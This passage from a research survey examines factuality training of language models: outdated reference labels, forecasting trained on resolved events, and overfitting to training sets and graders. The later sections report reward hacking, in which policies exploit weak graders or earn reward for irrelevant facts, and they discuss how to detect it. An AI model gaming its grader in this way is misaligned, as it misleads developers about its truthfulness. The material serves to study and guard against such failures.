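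Labels that were wrong from the start can do the same damage, but outdated labels all favour older facts. A model has probably read the old answer many times in its training text, so it will sometimes produce that answer, which GRPO can then reinforce. Wilson and colleagues found that reward errors matter most when they push a model in the same direction. If that also holds for factual questions, outdated labels could make a policy prefer older facts on questions outside the training set.

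### How many labels are outdated

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem in five widely used question sets. A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, whose answers can change. A program searched the web for the current answers on July 18 and 19, 2025. Another model compared these with the stored answers and with answers from eight language models released in 2023 and 2024.

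| Question set | Time-sensitive questions | Of these, outdated labels | Of these, current answers marked wrong (range over eight models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 11–22% |

Between 24% and 64% of the labels for time-sensitive questions were outdated. Among all questions, the share with outdated labels was 0.8% in TriviaQA and 8.8% in BoolQ. GPT-4o mini gave up-to-date answers most often on all five datasets, and on four of them it was also most often marked wrong for doing so.

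The search also made mistakes. Annotators checked 105 of its results and judged 89.5% of them accurate. A wrong search result will usually disagree with a correct label, so search errors could account for up to about ten percentage points of each share of labels counted as outdated.

Both ends of the range also fit poorly with other figures in the paper. On BoolQ, GPT-4o mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions, including 17.1% where the label differed. The label was therefore current for at least 60.7% of the questions, so at most 39.3% were outdated, far below 64%. On Natural Questions, the figures imply that GPT-4o mini gave the new answer to 192 of the 193 questions with outdated labels, but the right answer to only 103 of the other 605. Such a large gap is implausible, so the true outdated share there is probably above 24%.

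The last column of the table matters more for training. For example, a training set might have 10,000 questions, of which 2,000 are time-sensitive, with one answer per question. If the reward penalizes a current answer on 20% of the time-sensitive questions, 400 rewards are wrong, or 4% of the total. This count leaves out cases in which the policy is rewarded for giving the old answer.

Jiang and colleagues studied testing and did not train any models. As a rough guide to the effect on training, accuracy fell by 1.5 points in Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments when 10% of the labels were made wrong. By that standard, 4% wrong labels would do little harm to the average score, but accuracy could still fall sharply on the facts that had changed. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same questions, one with the old labels and one with updated labels, and compare them on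 those facts.

### Answers newer than the model's knowledge

Updating the labels can create the opposite mismatch. If a label changed after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, a policy without access to documents will rarely sample the new answer. A right-or-wrong reward then either gives every sample 0, which provides no training signal, or reinforces a lucky guess. The three-level reward handles this case better because "I don't know" scores higher than the outdated answer and is a reasonable response to the question.

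Supervised fine-tuning is riskier, because it trains the model to write the new answer whether or not the model has any basis for it. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the reference answers and tested it on CRAG without web pages. False answers rose from 44.5% to 71.1%, and correct ones fell from 40.1% to 28.9%. They suspect that training on answers the model doesn't know teaches it to make things up. More than half of the increase in false answers could have come from questions the model previously declined, since it declined about 15% before fine-tuning and none afterwards. That wouldn't explain the fall in correct answers, but their explanation plausibly does. However, the test doesn't separate recent facts from obscure ones.

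### Stored labels of what the model knows

Labels can also describe the model rather than the world, and these go out of date as the model learns. In one version of TruthRL, Wei and colleagues marked the questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training, and used these labels in the reward. On a marked question, "I don't know" earned +1 and any other answer, even a correct one, earned −1. Other questions kept the usual rewards.

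| Reward | Truthfulness on CRAG | With stored labels |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 20.8 | 27.4 |
| Three-level | 37.2 | 32.7 |

The labels helped the binary reward but lowered the three-level reward's score. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

The arithmetic of GRPO supports this explanation. If a group contains only abstentions and false answers, the three-level reward gives abstentions 0 and false answers −1, while the version with stored labels gives them +1 and −1. GRPO computes the same advantages from both. The stored label matters only when a sampled answer is correct, which means that the label is out of date or that the original 256 samples missed a correct answer the model could already give. In a group with one correct answer, two abstentions and five false answers, the correct answer has an advantage of +2.12 under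 the ordinary three-level reward. With the stored label, its advantage is −0.58, the same as that of the false answers, so training suppresses a fact that the model has just started to produce.

Questions that a model always fails are worth keeping, because in experiments by Yang and colleagues, training only on questions the model had failed in all 128 attempts still produced 83% of the full gain. The size of TruthRL's drop is less certain than its direction, because each setting was run once and the average over four question sets fell by only 2.4 points.

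Majority-vote labels go out of date in a similar way. Wilson and colleagues took a model at step 20 of training and relabelled its questions with the majority answers of the untrained model. These old labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones (33% correct, compared with 35%), but they gave only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for fresh labels. The obvious remedy for both kinds of label is to recompute them during training. For TruthRL's labels, that would mean repeating the 256 samples per question, while the plain three-level reward gets the same information from the answers that GRPO already samples.

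### Keeping labels current

For facts about the world, developers have five main options:

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with fixed answers | Sorting the set once | No practice on facts that change |
| Questions that state a date | Rewriting questions and finding dated sources | Most users ask about the present without giving a date |
| Refreshed answers | Repeated checks by people or a search program | Answers age between updates |
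| Live search during training | Searches throughout the run | Search errors and outdated pages |
| Forecasts graded by later events | A dated news archive, or a long wait | Little direct teaching of current facts |

The easiest remedy is to remove time-sensitive questions. Jiang and colleagues used a model to find them. In a check of 150 questions, it missed none, but about one in six of the questions it flagged were not time-sensitive. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) sorts 4,031 questions into 12 classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, and marks those for which the timing depends on circumstances. A developer could use such labels to be more selective, keeping questions whose answers last for decades and dropping those whose answers change every month. However, training only on fixed facts does not reward a policy for recognizing that an answer may be out of date.

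A question with a changing answer can be kept if a date is added, because the answer to "Which country had the most people in 2015?" will not change. A program can also use the date to compute a reward. *TASTE* (2026) trains a policy to select evidence for dated questions, and part of the reward measures how well the selected passages match the question's date. If the question is unanswerable, the policy earns the reward for correctness only if it selects nothing.

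Keeping the answers current takes steady work. *FreshLLMs*, by Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, introduced FreshQA, a test set of about 600 questions whose answers people keep up to date. On the project page, the maintainers list 35 dated versions between February and October 2024, thank five people for help with updates and ask readers to report changes. A training set may have a hundred times as many questions, so a developer would probably have to automate most of the updating.

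Automatic updating is cheap but introduces new errors. Jiang and colleagues told their paper's reviewers that looking up current answers to 798 questions had cost $49.53, or about six cents each. At that rate, updating the 2,000 time-sensitive questions in the earlier example would cost about $124. Because the search is wrong 10.5% of the time, about 210 of the new labels would be false. Replacing every label would improve the set only if more than about a tenth of the old ones were outdated. It seems safer to use the search to find answers that disagree with the old labels and have a person settle them.

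Live search replaces the stored answer with web results retrieved during training. This avoids the ageing of cached documents like those in Binary RAR, but a search can still return an old page. Old text can strongly affect a model's answers. Each question in BoolQ comes with a passage, and some of the passages are now out of date. Without the passages, GPT-4o mini's answers to the time-sensitive questions matched the current facts 4.4 points more often than they matched the stored labels, but with the passages, they matched the current facts 14.9 points less often. This is partly because BoolQ tests reading comprehension, so a model is supposed to use the passage. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) isolates the effect better by counting the questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong after reading an outdated document. A grader that relies on search results could make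 the same mistake and reject a true answer.

### Forecasts graded by later events

The last remedy is to ask about events that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as the Ukrainian parliament's choice of a prime minister in July 2025. The model can't have memorised the answers to these questions. It is given only documents from before the event and states a probability with its answer. The outcome is the reference answer, and it doesn't go out of date because the question includes a date.

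Developers can train a model to forecast using events that have already happened but that the model treats as the future. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, because waiting for new events would make training too slow. They used language models to write and filter 52,183 short-answer questions from about 248,000 news articles. Filtering was essential because more than 40% of the questions selected at one stage contained their own answer. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, while training it on 10,000 fully filtered ones made it better.

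They also had to change the RLCR reward (a point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty), because it gives very little for a correct answer stated with low confidence, and most forecasts deserve low confidence. A policy trained on it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of the questions. Adding a second point for a correct answer reduced this to about 4% and improved accuracy.

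Three other projects trained larger models on resolved events. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated yes-or-no questions from news and had a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look up the outcomes without seeing the forecasts. The forecasting company Mantic describes a similar training run in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, which Thinking Machines published in March 2026. The newest project is *AlphaBet*, in which Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search a dated news archive and forecast each event on several dates.

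| Project and model | Training questions | Test measure | Before | After | Uninformed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, Qwen3 32B | 5,120 | Brier score, yes-or-no questions (lower is better) | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.25 |
| Mantic, gpt-oss-120b | about 10,000 | Metaculus score (higher is better) | 38.6 | 45.8 | 22.3 |
| Ye and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events | Brier score, several outcomes (lower is better) | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.771 |

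The last column gives the score of a forecaster who ignores the content of the question, for example by always saying 50%. The two Brier scores use different scales, so they can't be compared. All three models improved clearly, and Turtel and colleagues' model beat an untrained Qwen3 model with seven times as many parameters (0.211). The first two results come from companies that work on forecasting.

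Ye and colleagues also tested where their gain came from. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Articles found by the trained model improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. The policy mostly learned to turn evidence into better probabilities and learned somewhat less about searching. Using several forecast dates per event also helped, as training with one date per event reached only 0.668.

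A single outcome is a noisy training signal. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a die. The right forecast for a six is 1/6, but if a six comes up, a forecast of 100% earns the highest reward for that roll. Over many events, a proper scoring rule gives the right forecast the highest average reward, as long as each outcome keeps its proper weight.

Standard GRPO disturbs those weights. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 80% of the time and the sampled forecasts cluster around 80%. The Brier scores of these forecasts spread about four times as widely when the event fails to happen as when it happens. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference, so the failures lose the extra weight that would hold the forecast at 80%. In the formula that Ye and colleagues derive for large groups, each outcome's probability is divided by the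 spread of its scores. The forecast that training favours becomes

$$\frac{0.8/1}{0.8/1+0.2/4}\approx 0.94$$

and it rises further as the forecasts move up. In their experiments, dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities too extreme and worsened the scores, while accuracy stayed about the same. All three projects in the table left the division out.

The most relevant result for truthfulness is that forecasting practice also improved calibration on ordinary questions, which Chandak and colleagues tested with SimpleQA and two tests of academic knowledge. They suggest replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know". An earlier version of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* also reports fewer hallucinations on SimpleQA. A model trained this way may give better warning that its answer could be outdated, but it still needs a document to find the current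 one.

Forecasting question sets also go out of date, even though their labels stay true. A newer model's training text may cover the events, in which case the questions test its memory rather than its forecasting. Chandak and colleagues therefore present their method for generating questions as the part that will last, since a developer can run it again on later news for each new model.

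## Overfitting to the reference set and to the grader

A policy can earn more reward on its training questions without becoming more truthful on anything else. With automatic rewards, this overfitting takes three forms. The policy may memorise the reference answers, pick up habits that work only on the kind of question it trained on, or learn what one particular grader accepts. Different tests expose them:

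| Failure | New questions from the same set | Other kinds of question | A different grader, or people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Confirms the lack of gain |
| Narrow habits | Gain | No gain, or a loss | Confirms both results |
| Exploited grader | Gain | Often a gain | Gain shrinks or disappears |

A developer who tests only on spare questions from the training set, with the training grader, will catch memorising and miss the rest.

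### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce stored answers, easily leads to memorising. Yang and colleagues compared training methods on Natural Questions after removing test questions about facts in the training set. Supervised fine-tuning quickly fitted the training questions but raised Qwen2.5 7B's test accuracy only from 21.4% to 23.7%. GRPO on the same questions reached 34.1%.

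Memorising can also damage what a model already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2 and questions generated from Wikidata. They first asked the model each question many times. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and as highly known if its most likely answer was right under all ten prompts. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on different kinds of fact.

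A copy trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of held-out, highly known questions correctly at its best checkpoint, after five to ten passes through the data. After 50 passes, when it had learned every training answer, it got only 55.8% right. A copy trained for just as long on highly known facts scored 98.4%, so long training alone doesn't explain the damage. Across mixed training sets, a simple formula predicted test accuracy well:

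$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. Models learn unknown examples more slowly, so most of the harm comes late in training.

One explanation is that models imitate the responses they were trained on. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace et al., 2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses attached to unfamiliar training examples. The model learns to supply names and dates if those responses are confident names and dates, and to abstain if they are "I don't know".

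In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the damage in a small Qwen model, whose accuracy on held-out known facts fell by about 15 points as it learned unknown ones. They attribute this to interference between similar names. To test this, they taught the model that invented places lie in real countries. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), while others had random identifiers. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy on known facts fell by 10.3 points for city-like names and 2.1 for identifiers. With a million, it fell by 39 points for city-like names and at most 4 for identifiers. Names that mixed the two styles caused intermediate drops.

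Their explanation treats the model's memory as a table of associations. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of country y as an answer for Milan by roughly

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\;k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

where η is the size of the training step, each k is the model's internal representation of a place, each u is the direction that raises one answer's score, and ū is the average direction of the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two places overlap. It is large for two city-like names and small for a city and a random identifier, so learning about Bergadena also pushes Milan towards Greece.

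Kaplan and colleagues argue that the result is evidence against the imitation explanation, because both sets of names would teach the same habit of answering without knowing. But they measured forgetting of facts the model once knew, while Kang and colleagues studied questions the model had never been able to answer, so each explanation could be right for a different kind of error.

The mixture of known and unknown facts matters too. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with four attributes, such as a university and a field of study, and taught a small model about some of them before fine-tuning. The damage was worst when all the training examples of one attribute concerned unknown people, which cut accuracy on that attribute for known people by more than half. Keeping some known people among the examples greatly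 reduced the damage, as did adding a few known facts near the end of training.

All of this concerns supervised fine-tuning. GRPO can reinforce only answers that the policy has produced, so it never trains the model to give an answer it doesn't know. This probably explains why Yang and colleagues got most of their gain from questions that the model had answered wrongly in all 128 samples, when similar questions caused the harm in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. Yang and colleagues' gain also extended to facts outside the training set, in a pattern that memorised training answers couldn't produce. Among the Natural Questions test items that the models first got wrong, training fixed 6–13% of those whose right answer had never appeared in 128 samples, and about 52% of those where it had appeared 9 to 16 times.

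### TruthRL outside its training set

Wei and colleagues used TruthRL, which rewards abstaining more than answering falsely, to train models only on CRAG, then tested them on three other question sets. With retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B's false answers fell from 50.7% to 24.9% on Natural Questions, from 49.0% to 14.9% on HotpotQA and from 73.0% to 15.9% on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. Correct answers rose on all three. Without retrieval, correct answers stayed level or fell slightly, so mainly the abstaining carried over.

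They also tried GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that have little to do with recalling facts:

| Training on CRAG | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

The third row suggests a cause other than memorising for the collapse after supervised fine-tuning. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning used the same questions and lost only 3.5 points, but it trained the model on its own written reasoning, whereas supervised fine-tuning used bare reference answers. A model that has learned to give bare answers may no longer write out the steps a mathematics problem needs, and so fail even if it has forgotten no mathematics. Having the fine-tuned model write out its working again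 would show how much of the loss comes from skipping those steps.

The same cause could explain R-Tuning's result. Its training data also consisted of bare answers, some of them "I don't know". If the model has to answer immediately and would be right about one time in six, it is usually better to decline. Imitation may also contribute, since the model had learned to say "I don't know" to questions it couldn't answer, and mathematics problems look nothing like CRAG questions. TruthRL's gain of 1.6 points is small enough to be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that TruthRL did not harm performance in mathematics.

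### The fourth round of DPO

When Wei and colleagues repeated DPO training on CRAG, results improved for three rounds and then got worse. The table shows the change on all four question sets, in percentages of correct, false and declined answers calculated from the published scores.

| Question set | Round 3: correct / false / declined | Round 4: correct / false / declined |
|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 57.5 / 29.5 / 13.0 | 52.9 / 33.9 / 13.2 |
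| Natural Questions | 52.1 / 37.1 / 10.8 | 48.8 / 44.5 / 6.7 |
| HotpotQA | 53.0 / 26.5 / 20.5 | 48.2 / 40.1 / 11.7 |
| MuSiQue | 14.7 / 33.7 / 51.6 | 13.2 / 52.7 / 34.1 |

Correct answers fell by a few points on every set, including CRAG, so narrow learning can't be the only cause. But abstention held steady on CRAG and dropped on every other set, by as much as 17.5 points on MuSiQue, as one would expect if the policy's abstentions had become tied to CRAG-like questions. Wei and colleagues blame the method's poor balance between trying new answers and repeating rewarded ones. Because there was only one run, the fourth round's poor results could also be due to chance.

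### From biographies to other questions

Two studies of long answers seem to disagree about whether factuality training carries over to new subjects. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained two Llama models on about 2,700 pairs of biographies each, ranked by FActScore. Besides new biographies, they tested general requests for information (FAVA), short questions about well-known people and other entities, and questions with a false premise. One of these asks why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in physics, when his was the prize for 1921. The DPO results, in percent, were:

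| Test | Llama 2 7B: before | Llama 2 7B: after | Llama 3 8B: before | Llama 3 8B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 91.9 |
| FAVA | 60.4 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| Short questions | 68.1 | 65.1 | 74.3 | 70.2 |
| False premises | 23.0 | 36.2 | 82.9 | 56.0 |

Four other preference-training methods also lowered both models' accuracy on short questions. Yuan and colleagues considered whether training had changed the models too little on new tasks or had taught them irrelevant habits. They counted how often the trained Llama 2 chose a word that the untrained model wouldn't have ranked first. This happened less than a third as often on FAVA as on biographies, so they concluded that training had changed the models too little on new tasks.

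That may explain the small gains on FAVA, but it can't explain Llama 3's 27-point fall on false premises, which is a large change in behaviour. Biography prompts never give a model a reason to reject the question, so a habit of going along with the user seems at least as likely an explanation for the fall. Adding about 2,000 training pairs in which the model judged single facts as true or false brought Llama 3 back up to 67.3% on false premises, still well below where it started.

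In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported better transfer. Their method marks each sentence of an answer as correct or not, then skips the false sentences in the preferred answer and the true ones in the rejected answer, so DPO doesn't reinforce errors or penalise facts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 questions covering 2,682 topics, none of them biography tasks. The model's FActScore on biographies rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Some of this gain came from making fewer claims, since supported claims per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2 and unsupported ones from 31.6 to 15.2.

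The variety of training topics seems to explain part of the difference between the studies. With a third of the data, training on one question from each of the 2,682 topics scored 69.0% on unseen topics, compared with 65.0% for three questions from each of 894. Closeness to the test topics also mattered. Training on the nearest topics, as measured by the model's own representations, scored 73.4%, compared with 68.9% for the farthest. Yuan and colleagues trained on one narrow task and tested on quite different ones, while Gu and colleagues trained on many topics and tested only long answers. Long answers were also the only kind of new task on which Yuan and colleagues' DPO models improved. Neither study shows that training on long answers helps with short questions or false premises.

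### Scores from a different grader

Gu and colleagues graded their test answers with FActScore and with the sentence checker that had built the training pairs. The score on unseen topics rose from 49.2% to 77.5% with the sentence checker and from 19.4% to 25.6% with FActScore. The two scales differ, because the checker counts sentences, while FActScore counts facts and can't credit true ones that its source doesn't mention. Still, the difference between a 28-point gain and a 6-point gain is reason to distrust the larger figure.

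However, the gain isn't purely an effect of the training grader. Gu and colleagues also used Tian and colleagues' method to train a model on pairs ranked by FActScore, and that model reached only 22.7% on FActScore. A policy that had only learned what the sentence checker accepts would be unlikely to beat that model on FActScore.

Yang and colleagues used one Qwen model both to reward answers and to score the tests. As a more direct check, they compared its grades with human grades on 200 answers from before and after training. Agreement rose from 89% to 95%, and the grader accepted no answer that people rejected. Agreement should have fallen if the policy had been exploiting the grader. A sample this small could still fail to reveal that the grader wrongly accepts a few percent of answers.

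In other experiments, policies clearly exploited their graders. In OpenAI's work on confessions, the policy exploited a deliberately weak grader, and at Meta, policies earned rewards for irrelevant facts. Chen and colleagues, who ran the Meta experiments, acknowledge that training against one checking system may have tuned their model to that system's quirks, and that no person validated the results. Reward models can also hallucinate, which makes the problem worse. Kang and colleagues found that such errors seriously weaken reinforcement learning for factuality, and that controlling how the reward model errs on unfamiliar material reduces the harm.

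### Why similar graders prove little

Three language models from different developers graded TruthRL's answers, and the gains were large under all three, so a quirk of a single grader can't explain them. But all three graders compared the answers with the same stored references, so none could detect a false reference answer, and models trained on similar texts tend to share mistakes.

Training makes graders' shared mistakes matter more. Suppose two graders each accept 10% of false answers. If their errors were independent, the second would accept only 10% of the false answers that the first accepts. With a correlation of 0.8, it would accept 82% of them. A policy that has learned to produce false answers that the first grader accepts would then score almost as well with the second. A better check is a grader that works from other evidence, such as one that searches documents when the training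 grader used stored answers, or a person who has time to look things up.

### Test questions in the training data

Test scores also overstate progress if test questions have leaked into the training data, because the policy may be repeating memorised answers rather than improving generally. Comparing the wording of questions can miss such leaks. "Who wrote *Emma*?" and "Which novel did Jane Austen publish in 1815?" share almost no words, but training on one can teach the policy the answer to the other. Yang and colleagues therefore searched for training questions similar in meaning to each test question and had a language model decide whether they concerned the same fact. They removed every test question that matched, and repeated this whenever they trained on one question set and tested on another. GRPO still raised accuracy across sets, except in combinations involving SimpleQA, where the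 models almost never produced a correct answer to reinforce.

Leaks into the original training text are harder to remove. Natural Questions and TriviaQA have been public for years, so most models were probably trained on some of their answers before reinforcement learning began. The baseline model has the same exposure, so a leak alone doesn't create a gain. But if reinforcement learning mainly makes stored answers easier to recall, it may help more on leaked questions than on new ones, and the measured gain would be too large.

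### What the safeguards can catch

Holding out whole subjects, as Gu and colleagues did, is a stronger test for memorising than holding out random questions. It can still overstate a model's performance when the held-out subjects are similar to the training subjects. Llama 3's losses on false premises also show why a test should include tasks absent from training, even if every subject is new.

Fresh questions protect against leaks, but only for a while. If they concern recent events, a model without search can do little except abstain, so new questions about older, obscure facts test recall better. A test also becomes less reliable when developers repeatedly use it to choose between models, because the chosen model then slightly overfits that test.

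Changing the grader works best as a final check, together with a sample of human marks collected after training. A better grader can also help during training, even if a developer can use it only occasionally, as it did for the stalled runs in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

Penalising a model for drifting protects known facts if the penalty applies to the model's outputs. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then penalised the model for departing from the copy's word probabilities while it learned new facts. Accuracy on held-out known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. Penalising changes to the model's weights helped much less. The output penalty also worked on 15,000 ordinary instructions, where it cut the drop in accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7. This evidence comes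 mostly from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the penalty also preserves the frozen copy's errors. It protects less well against exploitation of the grader, because a policy can add safe, irrelevant facts without moving far from its usual style.

Early stopping requires little extra computation and would have avoided most of the damage in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, but it would have left most of the unknown facts unlearned. Removing those facts from the training set worked about as well there. Knowing when to stop is hard because the training reward keeps rising while a policy exploits its grader. The fourth round of DPO lowered truthfulness by 9 points on CRAG but by 18 on HotpotQA. A developer therefore needs to monitor performance on questions from outside the training set, scored by a grader that is not used in the reward.
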